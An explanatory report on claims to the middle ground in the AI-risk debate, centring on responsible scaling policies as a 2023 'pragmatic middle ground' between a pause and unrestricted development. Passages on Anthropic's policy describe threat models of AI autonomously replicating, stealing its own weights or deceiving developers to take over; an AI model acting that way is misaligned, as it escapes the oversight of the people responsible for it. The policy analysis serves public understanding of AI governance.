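# Claims to the middle ground in the debate over AI risk

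## What it means to claim the middle ground

The debate over AI risk is about how dangerous artificial intelligence is likely to become and what governments and companies should do about it. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The sharpest disagreements are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in this debate often argue for their own view by saying that some people exaggerate the danger, others ignore it, and the sensible view lies somewhere between. This report uses the term "centrist framing" for presenting a position as reasonable because it lies between two others that the speaker describes as extreme.

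Journalists sometimes divide the field the same way. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP, sorts it into "doomers" (a mostly pejorative label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction), accelerationists, and "a cautious middle". Three camps are too few to describe the arguments of the past few years.

### The positions

Some researchers think advanced AI could be catastrophic because a system more capable than people might pursue unintended goals that leave no place for humans, and people might be unable to stop it. They also expect the technology to advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, and they point out that there is no second chance after extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found these to be leading arguments among pessimistic guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show that has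 hosted many AI researchers.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the usual example. In his 2023 manifesto, quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), he claims that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". AFP's explainer also lists David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. Accelerationists accuse people who warn of doom of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. AFP includes the computer scientist Yann LeCun in this camp too, though he makes a different argument. He expects AI capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up.

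Advocates of a pause want a halt to training more capable models, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works, asks for something much stronger, an international "off switch" that would let governments halt the development of superhuman AI. Opponents often respond to one of these requests as though it were the other.

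Some developers warn of the risk and build AI anyway. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes Anthropic's position as "peculiar". The company believes AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, but develops it as a "calculated bet", on the premise that powerful AI may be coming regardless. Critics call this hypocrisy. Responsible scaling, under which a developer states which capabilities require which safeguards, fits this position, and in 2023 its defenders presented it as a "pragmatic middle ground".

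Critics who put present harms first include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the institute she founded, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). These critics focus on racial bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many of them objected to the 2023 pause letter because they thought it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from what the industry was already doing. But DAIR also holds that people may refuse to build a harmful system even when they know how to, which for some applications is a stricter position than a six-month pause.

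Other people expect slow and fairly ordinary change. Ten of the podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' study saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others argued that new jobs have historically replaced those that machines destroyed. People with this view are probably underrepresented in the public debate, since someone who thinks AI is not such a big deal has less reason to argue about it.

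### How the framing works

Somebody who claims the middle has to do four things, usually without announcing any of them:

1. Choose a dimension along which to line up the positions, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how tightly governments should regulate.
2. Name two ends, with a person or a proposal to stand for each.
3. Treat the ends as comparable errors, so that leaning towards either is about equally foolish.
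4. Place one's own position between them.

The middle depends on which positions count as the ends. Suppose a government is deciding how long to halt the training of new models. One camp wants no halt and another wants six months, so three months looks moderate. Then a new group asks for twenty years. The midpoint is now ten years, and six months looks timid, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. If everyone expects the government to choose the midpoint, each camp has a reason to ask for more than it wants.

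Whether a person counts as a moderate also depends on whom a writer chooses to mark the extremes. AFP listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with Yudkowsky among the "doomers", and put OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the cautious middle. But Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models. He is an extremist if the range of views runs from him to Andreessen, but he is well inside the range if it starts with Yudkowsky.

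Treating the ends as comparable errors also requires argument, as Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper illustrates. They compare one manifesto-style text each from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, and conclude that all three present AI's future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. They offer "pragmatic" governance as the alternative to this dogmatism, which is a claim to the middle ground with three ends instead of two. DAIR fits their description poorly, because it explicitly denies that any technology is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev count it as determinist anyway, since it expects unjust institutions to go on producing unjust technology unless people resist. By that standard, almost anyone who warns that things will go badly without action is a determinist. And even if MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR do share the fault, MIRI could still be right about the danger.

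### Three claims that get run together

"The answer is somewhere in the middle" can mean that the truth lies between the two views, that the best policy lies between the two proposals, or that a policy between the two proposals is the best anyone can get adopted. Speakers who have given reasons for only one of these claims often go on as though they had established all three.

It is a fallacy, known as the argument to moderation, to infer that a view is true, or a policy best, merely because it lies between two others. If one person says a train leaves at noon and another says two o'clock, their disagreement is not evidence that it leaves at one. An intermediate policy can even be worse than either proposal. Suppose one engineer expects a five-metre flood and wants a six-metre wall, while another expects no flood and wants no wall. A three-metre wall would be flooded over if the first engineer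 is right and a waste of money if the second is. An intermediate policy is sometimes a safe choice, and there are formal ways to test when it is, but these tests depend on costs and outcomes rather than on the policy's position between the alternatives.

The room for compromise also depends on what people disagree about. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled the others. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values, less than the share of value premises in the arguments would predict. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman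 Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Podcast guests are not a random sample, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them. Still, the pattern matters for claims to the middle ground because people can bargain over conflicting interests, and sometimes over conflicting values, but not over whether a failure is recoverable. Koçak and colleagues suggest research and critical tests for disagreements about causes, and reserve negotiation for disagreements about values.

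The claim that an intermediate policy is the best anyone can win is a claim about politics. It can easily be true, but it needs evidence about who would vote for the policy, who would block the alternatives, and whether the concession would really win the opponents' support. *Compromise in Political Theory* (Spang, 2023) explains why a political concession doesn't commit anyone to a belief. Parties who reach a consensus change their minds, whereas parties who compromise keep their views and give up part of what they want, which settles the conflict in practice while the disagreement continues. Someone can therefore consistently support a weak AI bill as the best on offer and think that it falls far short of what the danger requires. It would be misleading, though, for the same person to then tell the public that the bill is about right.

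Not everyone separates compromise so sharply from the question of truth. Spang reports a dispute between May, who holds that moral compromise in politics is justified only by its practical results, and Weinstock, who thinks there are also reasons of principle. One of Weinstock's reasons is that human reasoning is limited, so if my opponents are as competent and well informed as I am, I should concede something because they may be right. But this argument requires someone to show that the opponents are competent, and it would apply equally if there were only one opponent and therefore no middle position. Spang also discusses Ford's point that compromises have third parties, who bear the consequences without having agreed to anything. Nearly everyone is a third party when a developer and a legislator agree on a rule for frontier AI.

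People who argue about which policies are politically achievable often invoke the Overton window, the range of policies that people can advocate publicly without proposing the unthinkable. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to his colleague Lehman (2009), Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue from less free to more free and observed that only a group of neighbouring policies is politically acceptable at any time. Politicians who support policies outside that group risk losing their seats. In the Mackinac Center's example, almost no American politician proposes to end all government involvement in schooling or to put all children in federally controlled schools, and the politically acceptable policies lie between these extremes.

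The Overton window often supports the middle as a description of what politicians will risk, but it doesn't show which policy is best. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, was once inside the window and no longer is. The Mackinac Center itself says that false beliefs can move the window just as true ones can, and cites the belief that inspectors would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Because the window moves, the claim that "this is the most we can get" goes out of date.

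None of this counts against intermediate views themselves. Somebody may think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely but far from negligible because the evidence supports that estimate, or favour testing requirements over a pause because testing would catch most of the danger with fewer drawbacks. These are good reasons, and they would be just as good if everyone else in the debate held the same view.

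### Why a single line misdescribes the debate

The actual debate does not fit very well on the line used so far, which centrist framing requires. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there are roughly three sides: pessimists who fear the end of the world, optimists who fear that regulation will deprive humanity of the benefits, and "realists" who mainly worry about what powerful people will do with AI. On almost every important question, one side disagrees with the other two, but which side that is depends on the question.

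| Question, as of 2023 | Mostly yes | Mostly no |
|---|---|---|
| Should existential risk be a big worry now? | Pessimists | Optimists, realists |
| Is too little regulation a greater danger than too much? | Pessimists, realists | Optimists |
| Is something like human-level AI likely within about five years? | Pessimists, optimists | Realists |

The post's main example is the Munk Debate of 2023, a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not, but for reasons that are hard to reconcile. LeCun said that AI would bring enormous benefits and that engineers would solve the technical problems. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term, and thought job losses and disinformation mattered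 more. Both hold the same position on a scale from "existential threat" to "no existential threat", so a listener who chose a midpoint between the teams would not know whether they were compromising with LeCun's argument or Mitchell's.

Readers of the post thought three sides were too few. One pointed out that Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power, so he belongs in two camps. The same reader noticed that the account has no place for people like Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who say the risk is serious but are keen to build AI. Altman and Yudkowsky seem to agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about how hard the danger is to prevent, which is a separate question. Another reader objected that calling one side "realist" prejudges the debate in its favour. The author agreed with much of this but said the labels were the least bad available.

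*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) disputes the supposed split between "AI ethics", concerned with harms that are happening now, and "AI safety", concerned with extinction. It accepts that there is a real difference, chiefly over how probable uncontrollable AI is, but lists many other questions on which people divide, including whether recent progress is a step change, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic, whether openly released models will pose a significant risk, and how far anyone can steer a technology. Answers to these may correlate with the ethics–safety split, but plenty of people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. People on both the political left and the political right disagree among themselves about whether to take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. The two supposed camps also support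 many of the same policies, so they could agree on what both already want without having to find a halfway point.

Some evidence suggests that the two-sided picture of experts' disagreement over control is not just a media invention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that their beliefs clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. But this division does not extend to policy. Anthropic and MIRI both take the possibility of uncontrollable AI very seriously, yet Anthropic builds frontier models and MIRI wants governments to be able to shut that work down.

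News organisations have started to notice that the debate has more than two sides. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presents a range of competing voices and ideologies. A claim to the middle ground therefore has to name the dimension it refers to. Anthropic is close to the pause advocates on how bad things could get, and close to Nvidia on whether to keep building. Averaging those two positions would make the company sound moderate, even though it holds a strong view on each question.

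## Responsible scaling as a "pragmatic middle ground", 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key developers. If the companies couldn't arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on making existing models safer and more accurate would continue. The signatories pointed out that society had already held back from other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning.

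The companies did not pause. In September 2023 Anthropic and ARC Evals (now called METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed an alternative, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). "Scaling" here means making models more capable by using more computing power or better methods. The signatories of the letter wanted developers to stop until someone could show that continuing was safe, whereas under an RSP a developer continues until its own tests show that continuing is dangerous.

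### How a responsible scaling policy works

According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a developer that writes such a policy must decide which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, which safeguards would be enough, and how it will test for those capabilities. It must also decide how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments, and whether it is prepared to stop improving its models if a dangerous capability emerges before the necessary safeguards are in place.

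Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

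Autonomous replication means that a model acquires resources, copies itself and keeps itself running without human help. Anthropic listed the tasks this would require, with advice from ARC Evals, and set the threshold at a 50% success rate across them. The tasks measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it. A model that could pass only after further tuning also counted as level 3 if the tuning cost less than 1% of the original training, because a thief could tune a stolen model in the same way.

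Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same capability without any improvement in training methods. Since a model might become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed to have models start failing at one-sixth of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, models would start to fail at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would have to be tested again by 396, before it became dangerous.

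If a model crossed the threshold, training could continue only if the safeguards for level 3 were ready. The main one was security strong enough that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model, and even a state would have to spend heavily to do it. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests and resume if the old ones turned out to be far too cautious, but otherwise the pause would last until the safeguards existed. If a model had already overshot the level, senior staff would lock it down and decide whether to delete it.

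Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes the British government's support for responsible scaling policies and calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's own policy. Anthropic also promises to manage its finances so that it can afford a pause.

Anthropic's policy had two large gaps. It did not define level 4, where Anthropic expected to place models that could survive indefinitely in the real world, and promised only that the definition would come before Anthropic trained a level 3 model. It also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, in an emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR's general proposal had a broader exception. A developer could keep scaling if it judged the risks from its competitors unacceptably high and had exhausted the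 alternatives, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, most thoroughly in 2026.

### Who put it in the middle

ARC Evals published its proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) on 26 September 2023. The first reason the original version gave for liking RSPs was that they were "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want measures such as a moratorium, and people who think it is too early to worry about catastrophe. ARC Evals argued that both groups should be able to accept an RSP without first agreeing on how likely the danger is, because development would continue unless tests found dangerous capabilities.

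On this description, an RSP is an agreement to run tests between people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, rather than a compromise between their views. It can satisfy both sides only if they trust the tests and accept the risk to people in the meantime. METR acknowledged that the tests would have to be accurate enough, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the warning signs without constant false alarms.

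Anthropic used a milder version of the same framing when it announced its policy. It wrote that it had designed the safety levels "to strike a balance" between targeting catastrophic risk and encouraging beneficial uses (Anthropic, 2023). It also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products.

Dario Amodei went further on 6 October, in an episode of The Logan Bartlett Show, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. To explain the policy, he described "one extreme side" on which people build and release things as fast as possible. People at the other extreme, for whose view he had some sympathy, find the technology really scary. The most extreme version of that view was to stop building, indefinitely or for a specified period, which made no more sense to him than going at full speed.

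This is a full example of centrist framing, and it depends on which positions Amodei treated as the extremes. He grouped a six-month halt with a permanent one and contrasted both with building without any restraint. Elsewhere in the interview, in a passage that a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum later quoted, he said that the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Most people who signed the pause letter could have said the same about a pause, because they thought it was already necessary.

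Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had spent months helping to get responsible scaling policies (RSPs) adopted. He opened his post of 27 October, *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky 2023), by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on the current path. If it were all up to him, he wrote, the world would pause now. His pause would cover chip production and algorithms as well as large training runs, and he thought the right length could plausibly be decades.

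But it wasn't up to him, and he was unsure about the partial pauses that campaigning might produce instead. A ban on large training runs, for example, might leave companies free to keep improving chips and algorithms. When the ban ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. He thought, with little confidence, that a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, and that a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad.

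RSPs, by contrast, seemed to him "a robustly good compromise with people who have different views from mine". People who found the risks far-fetched could still agree that certain test results would justify stopping, and their agreement might lead to regulation. He added that people who agree on some conditions for a pause can still hold that other conditions would justify one.

Amodei argued that the policy between the extremes was the best one, whereas Karnofsky argued that it was the best one he could hope to get many people to accept. Neither argued that the truth about the danger lay in the middle. According to several participants in the forum debates, Amodei himself put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%, which is alarmingly high for a moderate.

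Siméon Campos, who works on AI standards, told Karnofsky that "compromise" was the wrong word because it covered only people more optimistic than Karnofsky, and not those more pessimistic. He said it was like calling a global limit on computing power a good compromise with everyone who disagrees, and adding a footnote that "everyone" meant only the pessimists. Karnofsky accepted the description and said he thought that, given how things stood, compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. That is a reasonable political judgement, but it means that RSPs were a concession by worried people to less worried people, and pause advocates had not agreed to any compromise.

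### Whether an RSP is a kind of pause

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued under the name evhub that RSPs and a pause need not be opposed. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He considered this more concrete than calling for a "pause", which he thought gave companies and governments no guidance on what to do. Even people who want to stop for good, he thought, would do best to push for an RSP with thresholds that are practically impossible to meet.

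Hubinger also gave political reasons. The strictest parts of an RSP apply only to future models, and companies find it easier to give up possible future profits than present ones. Early successes make later ones easier. Governments are good at dealing with an industry in which most companies have accepted a standard and a few have not, so voluntary policies could become the basis for law. He wanted such laws, and wanted them stricter than the companies' own policies. Eventually, the laws would forbid developers from training a model capable of taking over unless they understood its internal workings well enough to rule out deception.

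Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that this missed the letter's purpose. Its signatories were objecting to an out-of-control race to run larger and larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not to any particular capability, and they wanted the pause to last until somebody could provide those assurances. He argued that a company that pauses until it thinks things are safe still faces competitive pressure not to pause and to resume as soon as it can. He wanted developers to have to convince an outside body before they went ahead. He also warned against assuming that a pause would be temporary, because it might turn out that nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe.

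He had the stronger argument about the 2023 policies. Hubinger is right that a pause with a condition for ending it and an RSP with a very strict threshold can be equivalent on paper. But under its own policy, Anthropic ran the tests, judged whether the tests had been over-cautious, and could change the policy with its board's approval after consulting a trust it had set up. Hubinger's argument works better for the laws he hoped would follow than for the voluntary policy he was defending.

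Hubinger had also written that, with careful engineering, developers could reliably test models for dangerous capabilities. David Krueger, an AI researcher, disagreed strongly, arguing that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models and that nobody can predict when. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Hubinger admitted that his statement had probably been too strong, but thought the problem was "not that bad", partly because chain of thought didn't help much on most tasks. This proved a poor forecast, as within a year OpenAI had released a model trained specifically to reason at length before answering, and it was far better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. As a precaution, Hubinger proposed that once a model became good enough at correcting its own errors, an RSP could have the developer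 release it only where the developer could test in advance the prompts and tools people would use with it.

### The comparison with ordinary risk management

Campos made a more technical objection. He compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, and concluded that RSPs left out the standard's most basic step.

An organisation that follows the standard first decides what likelihood and severity of risk it will accept. It then lists everything that might go wrong, estimates each risk, and takes measures until the remaining risk is below the limit. Afterwards it monitors the risks and reports to the people affected by them. Under an RSP, the developer starts with a few capabilities and tests for them. Campos thought this testing was a useful form of monitoring but could not show that a model which passes is safe enough,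 because nobody had defined "safe enough".

Campos's best example was the word "unlikely". Anthropic's policy described a level 3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world or to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He pointed out that the word might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that for catastrophes the difference is enormous. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, requires a reactor design's calculated chance of core damage to be at most one in 10,000 a year, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million.

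Campos argued that if a developer can't show that a risk is low, that is a failure of risk management and a reason not to go ahead. This was his answer to the objection that engineers understand nuclear reactors, while any such figure for AI would be little more than a guess. Nuclear engineers also began making these estimates in the 1970s, when they understood accidents poorly, and he thought that making them had taught the industry caution.

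People in this debate disagreed widely about how much risk the same policy allowed. Campos had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew about the yearly chance that a level 3 model would cause human extinction, and several gave figures above 1%, some as high as 5%. This informal poll is weak evidence of the actual risk. But Paul Christiano, who had devised much of the idea of RSPs, thought it well over 90% likely that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and another defender thought level 3 models were almost certainly too weak to cause an existential one. If Anthropic had stated how much risk it would accept, outsiders could at least have argued about whether it was meeting its own standard.

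Campos also objected that RSPs had no systematic way of finding dangers nobody had thought of. He argued that the exception for reckless competitors, which he called the "white knight clause", made the commitments worthless because every company considers itself one of the good ones. He gave Anthropic credit for making its exception narrower than METR's. He also conceded that the ISO standards were themselves weak, at least according to experts from industries such as medical devices.

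Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling", which he said amounts to announcing, before anyone has run the tests, that scaling will continue. A reader of Hubinger's post compared it to a "responsible fishing policy", which may restrict fishing in various ways but plainly implies that there will be fishing. Campos suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He wanted every RSP to state that its measures might well not be enough and that governments should not adopt them as public policy.

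Christiano largely accepted the criticism of the name. He believed that very good RSPs, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. But if a 1% chance of extinction remained, he thought people could fairly complain that private companies were not being "responsible" in causing that risk.

Campos disputed that an RSP is a good policy, and his objections did not depend on whether anyone called it moderate. One defender of RSPs agreed that the current policies were insufficient, but thought the main disagreement was over whether adopting them would make stronger regulation easier or harder to get later. The defender expected AI's growing economic importance to create many more occasions for legislation, while Campos thought there might be too little time to correct a weak law. Comparing standards could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about politics and the speed of AI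 progress.

### Whether compromise is called for

A reader of Karnofsky's post objected to the framing itself. To this reader, ARC Evals and Karnofsky both seemed to assume that the way forward was to compromise, but some disagreements shouldn't be settled that way. If someone wants to kill me, the reader wrote, I won't negotiate over "how many limbs I'm okay with them taking". The reader admitted that the example was extreme, but thought it was perhaps not so far from a situation in which the head of a company gives a 10–25% chance that the technology he is building will cause a massive catastrophe or end the human race.

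Karnofsky answered that he had never treated compromise as decisive. He said that, other things being equal, a compromise has an advantage because more people can unite behind it.

The analogy works well against Amodei's version of the middle. A compromise halfway between a murderer and a victim is still an outrage, because the murderer has no claim to any of the victim's limbs. Anyone who thinks that AI developers have no right to impose such a risk on the public will feel the same about a policy halfway between imposing all of it and imposing none. Concluding that such a policy is best just because it is in the middle is the fallacy called the argument to moderation. Unlike murder, AI also promises large benefits to many people. A developer could say that these benefits justify some risk, but would then have to defend that particular amount of risk.

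The analogy is much weaker against Karnofsky's version. Hostages often do well to bargain with their captors, however unjust the demands, if the alternative is worse. Whether they should depends on their chances of escape, which here means the chances of winning a real pause. But they should not tell other people that the terms are fair.

One reader of Karnofsky's post argued that a responsible scaling policy (RSP) improves on having no policy only if people don't mistake it for sufficient protection. Companies have more reason to pass a test than to make sure their systems are safe, the reader said, so a set of imperfect tests could make dangerous models look safe. Karnofsky had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote in the post that it felt "icky" to fight an improvement merely because somebody might mistake it for enough, and that if the public wanted stricter rules, he expected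 politicians to treat the companies' policies as a minimum. The reader replied that this misdescribed the argument, since something that misleads people about the danger may not be an improvement. Settling the disagreement would have required evidence of how policymakers understood RSPs, and there was hardly any in October 2023.

### Whether a moratorium was unrealistic

Another critic, commenting on Hubinger's post, objected less to the content of RSPs than to how their supporters talked about them. To this critic, the supporters seemed to be telling governments not to listen to people with stronger demands and to trust the industry to find a pragmatic middle ground. The critic would have been more sympathetic if they had said that a moratorium, a licensing regime or a cap on computing power would be great, and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime.

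The critic first wrote that ARC Evals had called supporters of a moratorium extreme. When someone asked for the passage, there was none, and the critic corrected the comment to say that ARC had implied these supporters were unrealistic and had placed them at one extreme end of a spectrum, opposite people who don't worry about catastrophes at all. The word "extreme" came from Amodei. The correction was fair to ARC, but the complaint still holds, because ARC suggested that a moratorium was impractical by calling responsible scaling "pragmatic" and placing a moratorium at the end of the range.

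The critic was attacking the claim that a middle policy is the most anyone can get. The critic argued that the chance of a moratorium depends partly on what experts say about it. The more often respected safety organisations call a proposal unrealistic, the less realistic it becomes, so even a sincere forecast of this kind influences the outcome.

That argument has limits, since experts can't make a policy achievable just by endorsing it, and some people disagreed about how far a pause was from being achievable. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, told Karnofsky that surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, so it was inside the public's Overton window even if people in the AI industry thought it extreme. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the public might support a pause on training larger models. He doubted that this support would extend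 to Karnofsky's preferred pause, which would probably destroy companies like Nvidia and eliminate a great many jobs if it lasted more than ten years. This suggests that both public support for a pause and its feasibility depend on the kind of pause proposed.

Hubinger told the critic that he was happy to see people pushing for strong measures. He didn't think RSPs were all the world needed, but he thought they were the most effective way he knew of to bring about a pause. Several readers replied that "pauses done right" was then an odd title, since it implied that everybody else was doing them wrong.

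Christiano wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because not every company would adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to choose. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce the risk more than even very good RSPs, but that it would be difficult and costly, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make regulation easier, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make it harder. He said he was not an expert on that question and was relying on the impressions of people with more policy experience.

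### Whether the moderates were hiding their views

The harshest criticism was about honesty. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour had been talking to politicians, investors and safety researchers about a moratorium. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) describes a line of reasoning they kept hearing in private. People told them that it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but that this was infeasible, so they should advocate something feasible instead. These people also feared that if they said what they really thought, others would find them extreme and stop listening to their feasible proposal, so they would keep quiet about their real view without telling any outright lies.

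Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads people to believe something false. They also think it is self-defeating, because everyone who keeps quiet to sound reasonable makes it harder for the next person to speak. In their view, the moderates are largely responsible for the Overton window they complain about. Companies and politicians had told Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority, and that most people in AI safety saw an acceptable way to continue scaling. The two blamed RSPs for this, singling out Amodei's remark about extremes and ARC's "pragmatic middle ground".

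A reader named Daniel objected that it isn't dishonest to campaign for your second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and this is honest unless they hide elsewhere that they would prefer $20. Likewise, someone can believe that an ideal society would pause and still think RSPs are the better thing to campaign for in the actual one. Another reader suspected that many of the silent people didn't believe that all progress should stop, in which case Leahy and Alfour were treating ordinary disagreement as dishonesty.

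Daniel was right about the principle, and his condition was the part that mattered in 2023. A campaigner who calls $15 the sensible middle between $20 and nothing gives the audience a reason to think $20 would be too much. The campaigner has gone from saying "this is what we can get" to saying "this is about right", and Leahy and Alfour were really complaining that RSP supporters were doing the same. One commenter, who found Leahy and Alfour's tone too combative, gave an example of why people had become suspicious. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman talked about jobs. When another witness objected that he had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

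Leahy and Alfour had said their opponents could easily prove them wrong by writing publicly that AI progress would stop in a saner world. They complained that the "loudest silence" was Christiano's. At almost the same time, Christiano published his view that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He also thought the current risk was low enough to make continued development defensible, given a good enough plan for detecting and responding to danger. Within days, Karnofsky stated that he would pause AI development worldwide if he could. He explained that people had been asking where he stood and that he didn't want his silence taken for opposition.

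Leahy and Alfour were therefore right that some of the most prominent advocates of the middle policy held views much closer to their own than the public could have guessed, but wrong that these people would refuse to say so. Greg Colbourn, an advocate of a pause, read the first half of Karnofsky's post and agreed with nearly all of it. He wondered how far the family's stake in Anthropic explained why Karnofsky ultimately preferred RSPs. A financial interest doesn't refute an argument, but this one rested on Karnofsky's personal judgement about what was politically possible, and readers had little besides that interest to help them assess it.

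ARC Evals edited its page on 26 October, a month after publishing it, and changed the heading "A pragmatic middle ground" to "Broad appeal". It now wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". In a footnote, it explained that readers had worried the page would be misunderstood to mean that RSPs could replace regulation, or that conditional pauses were as good as an immediate pause would be if the world could reliably achieve one. The original page had described adopting an RSP as a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" when scaling becomes too dangerous. In the new version, adoption should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so.

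## What became of the responsible scaling compromise

Under the bargain of 2023, developers would keep building more capable models but would stop if their safeguards fell behind. The companies already wanted to keep building, so people worried about AI would gain something only if developers kept the promise to stop. By 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about whether they would.

### Other developers follow

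OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This made the promise to stop an international pledge, but nobody had the power to enforce it.

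*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such frameworks. That is fewer than signed in Seoul, but still a large number to have imitated a voluntary policy.

### What Anthropic changed before 2026

The original policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated its level 3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that their cost was reasonable.

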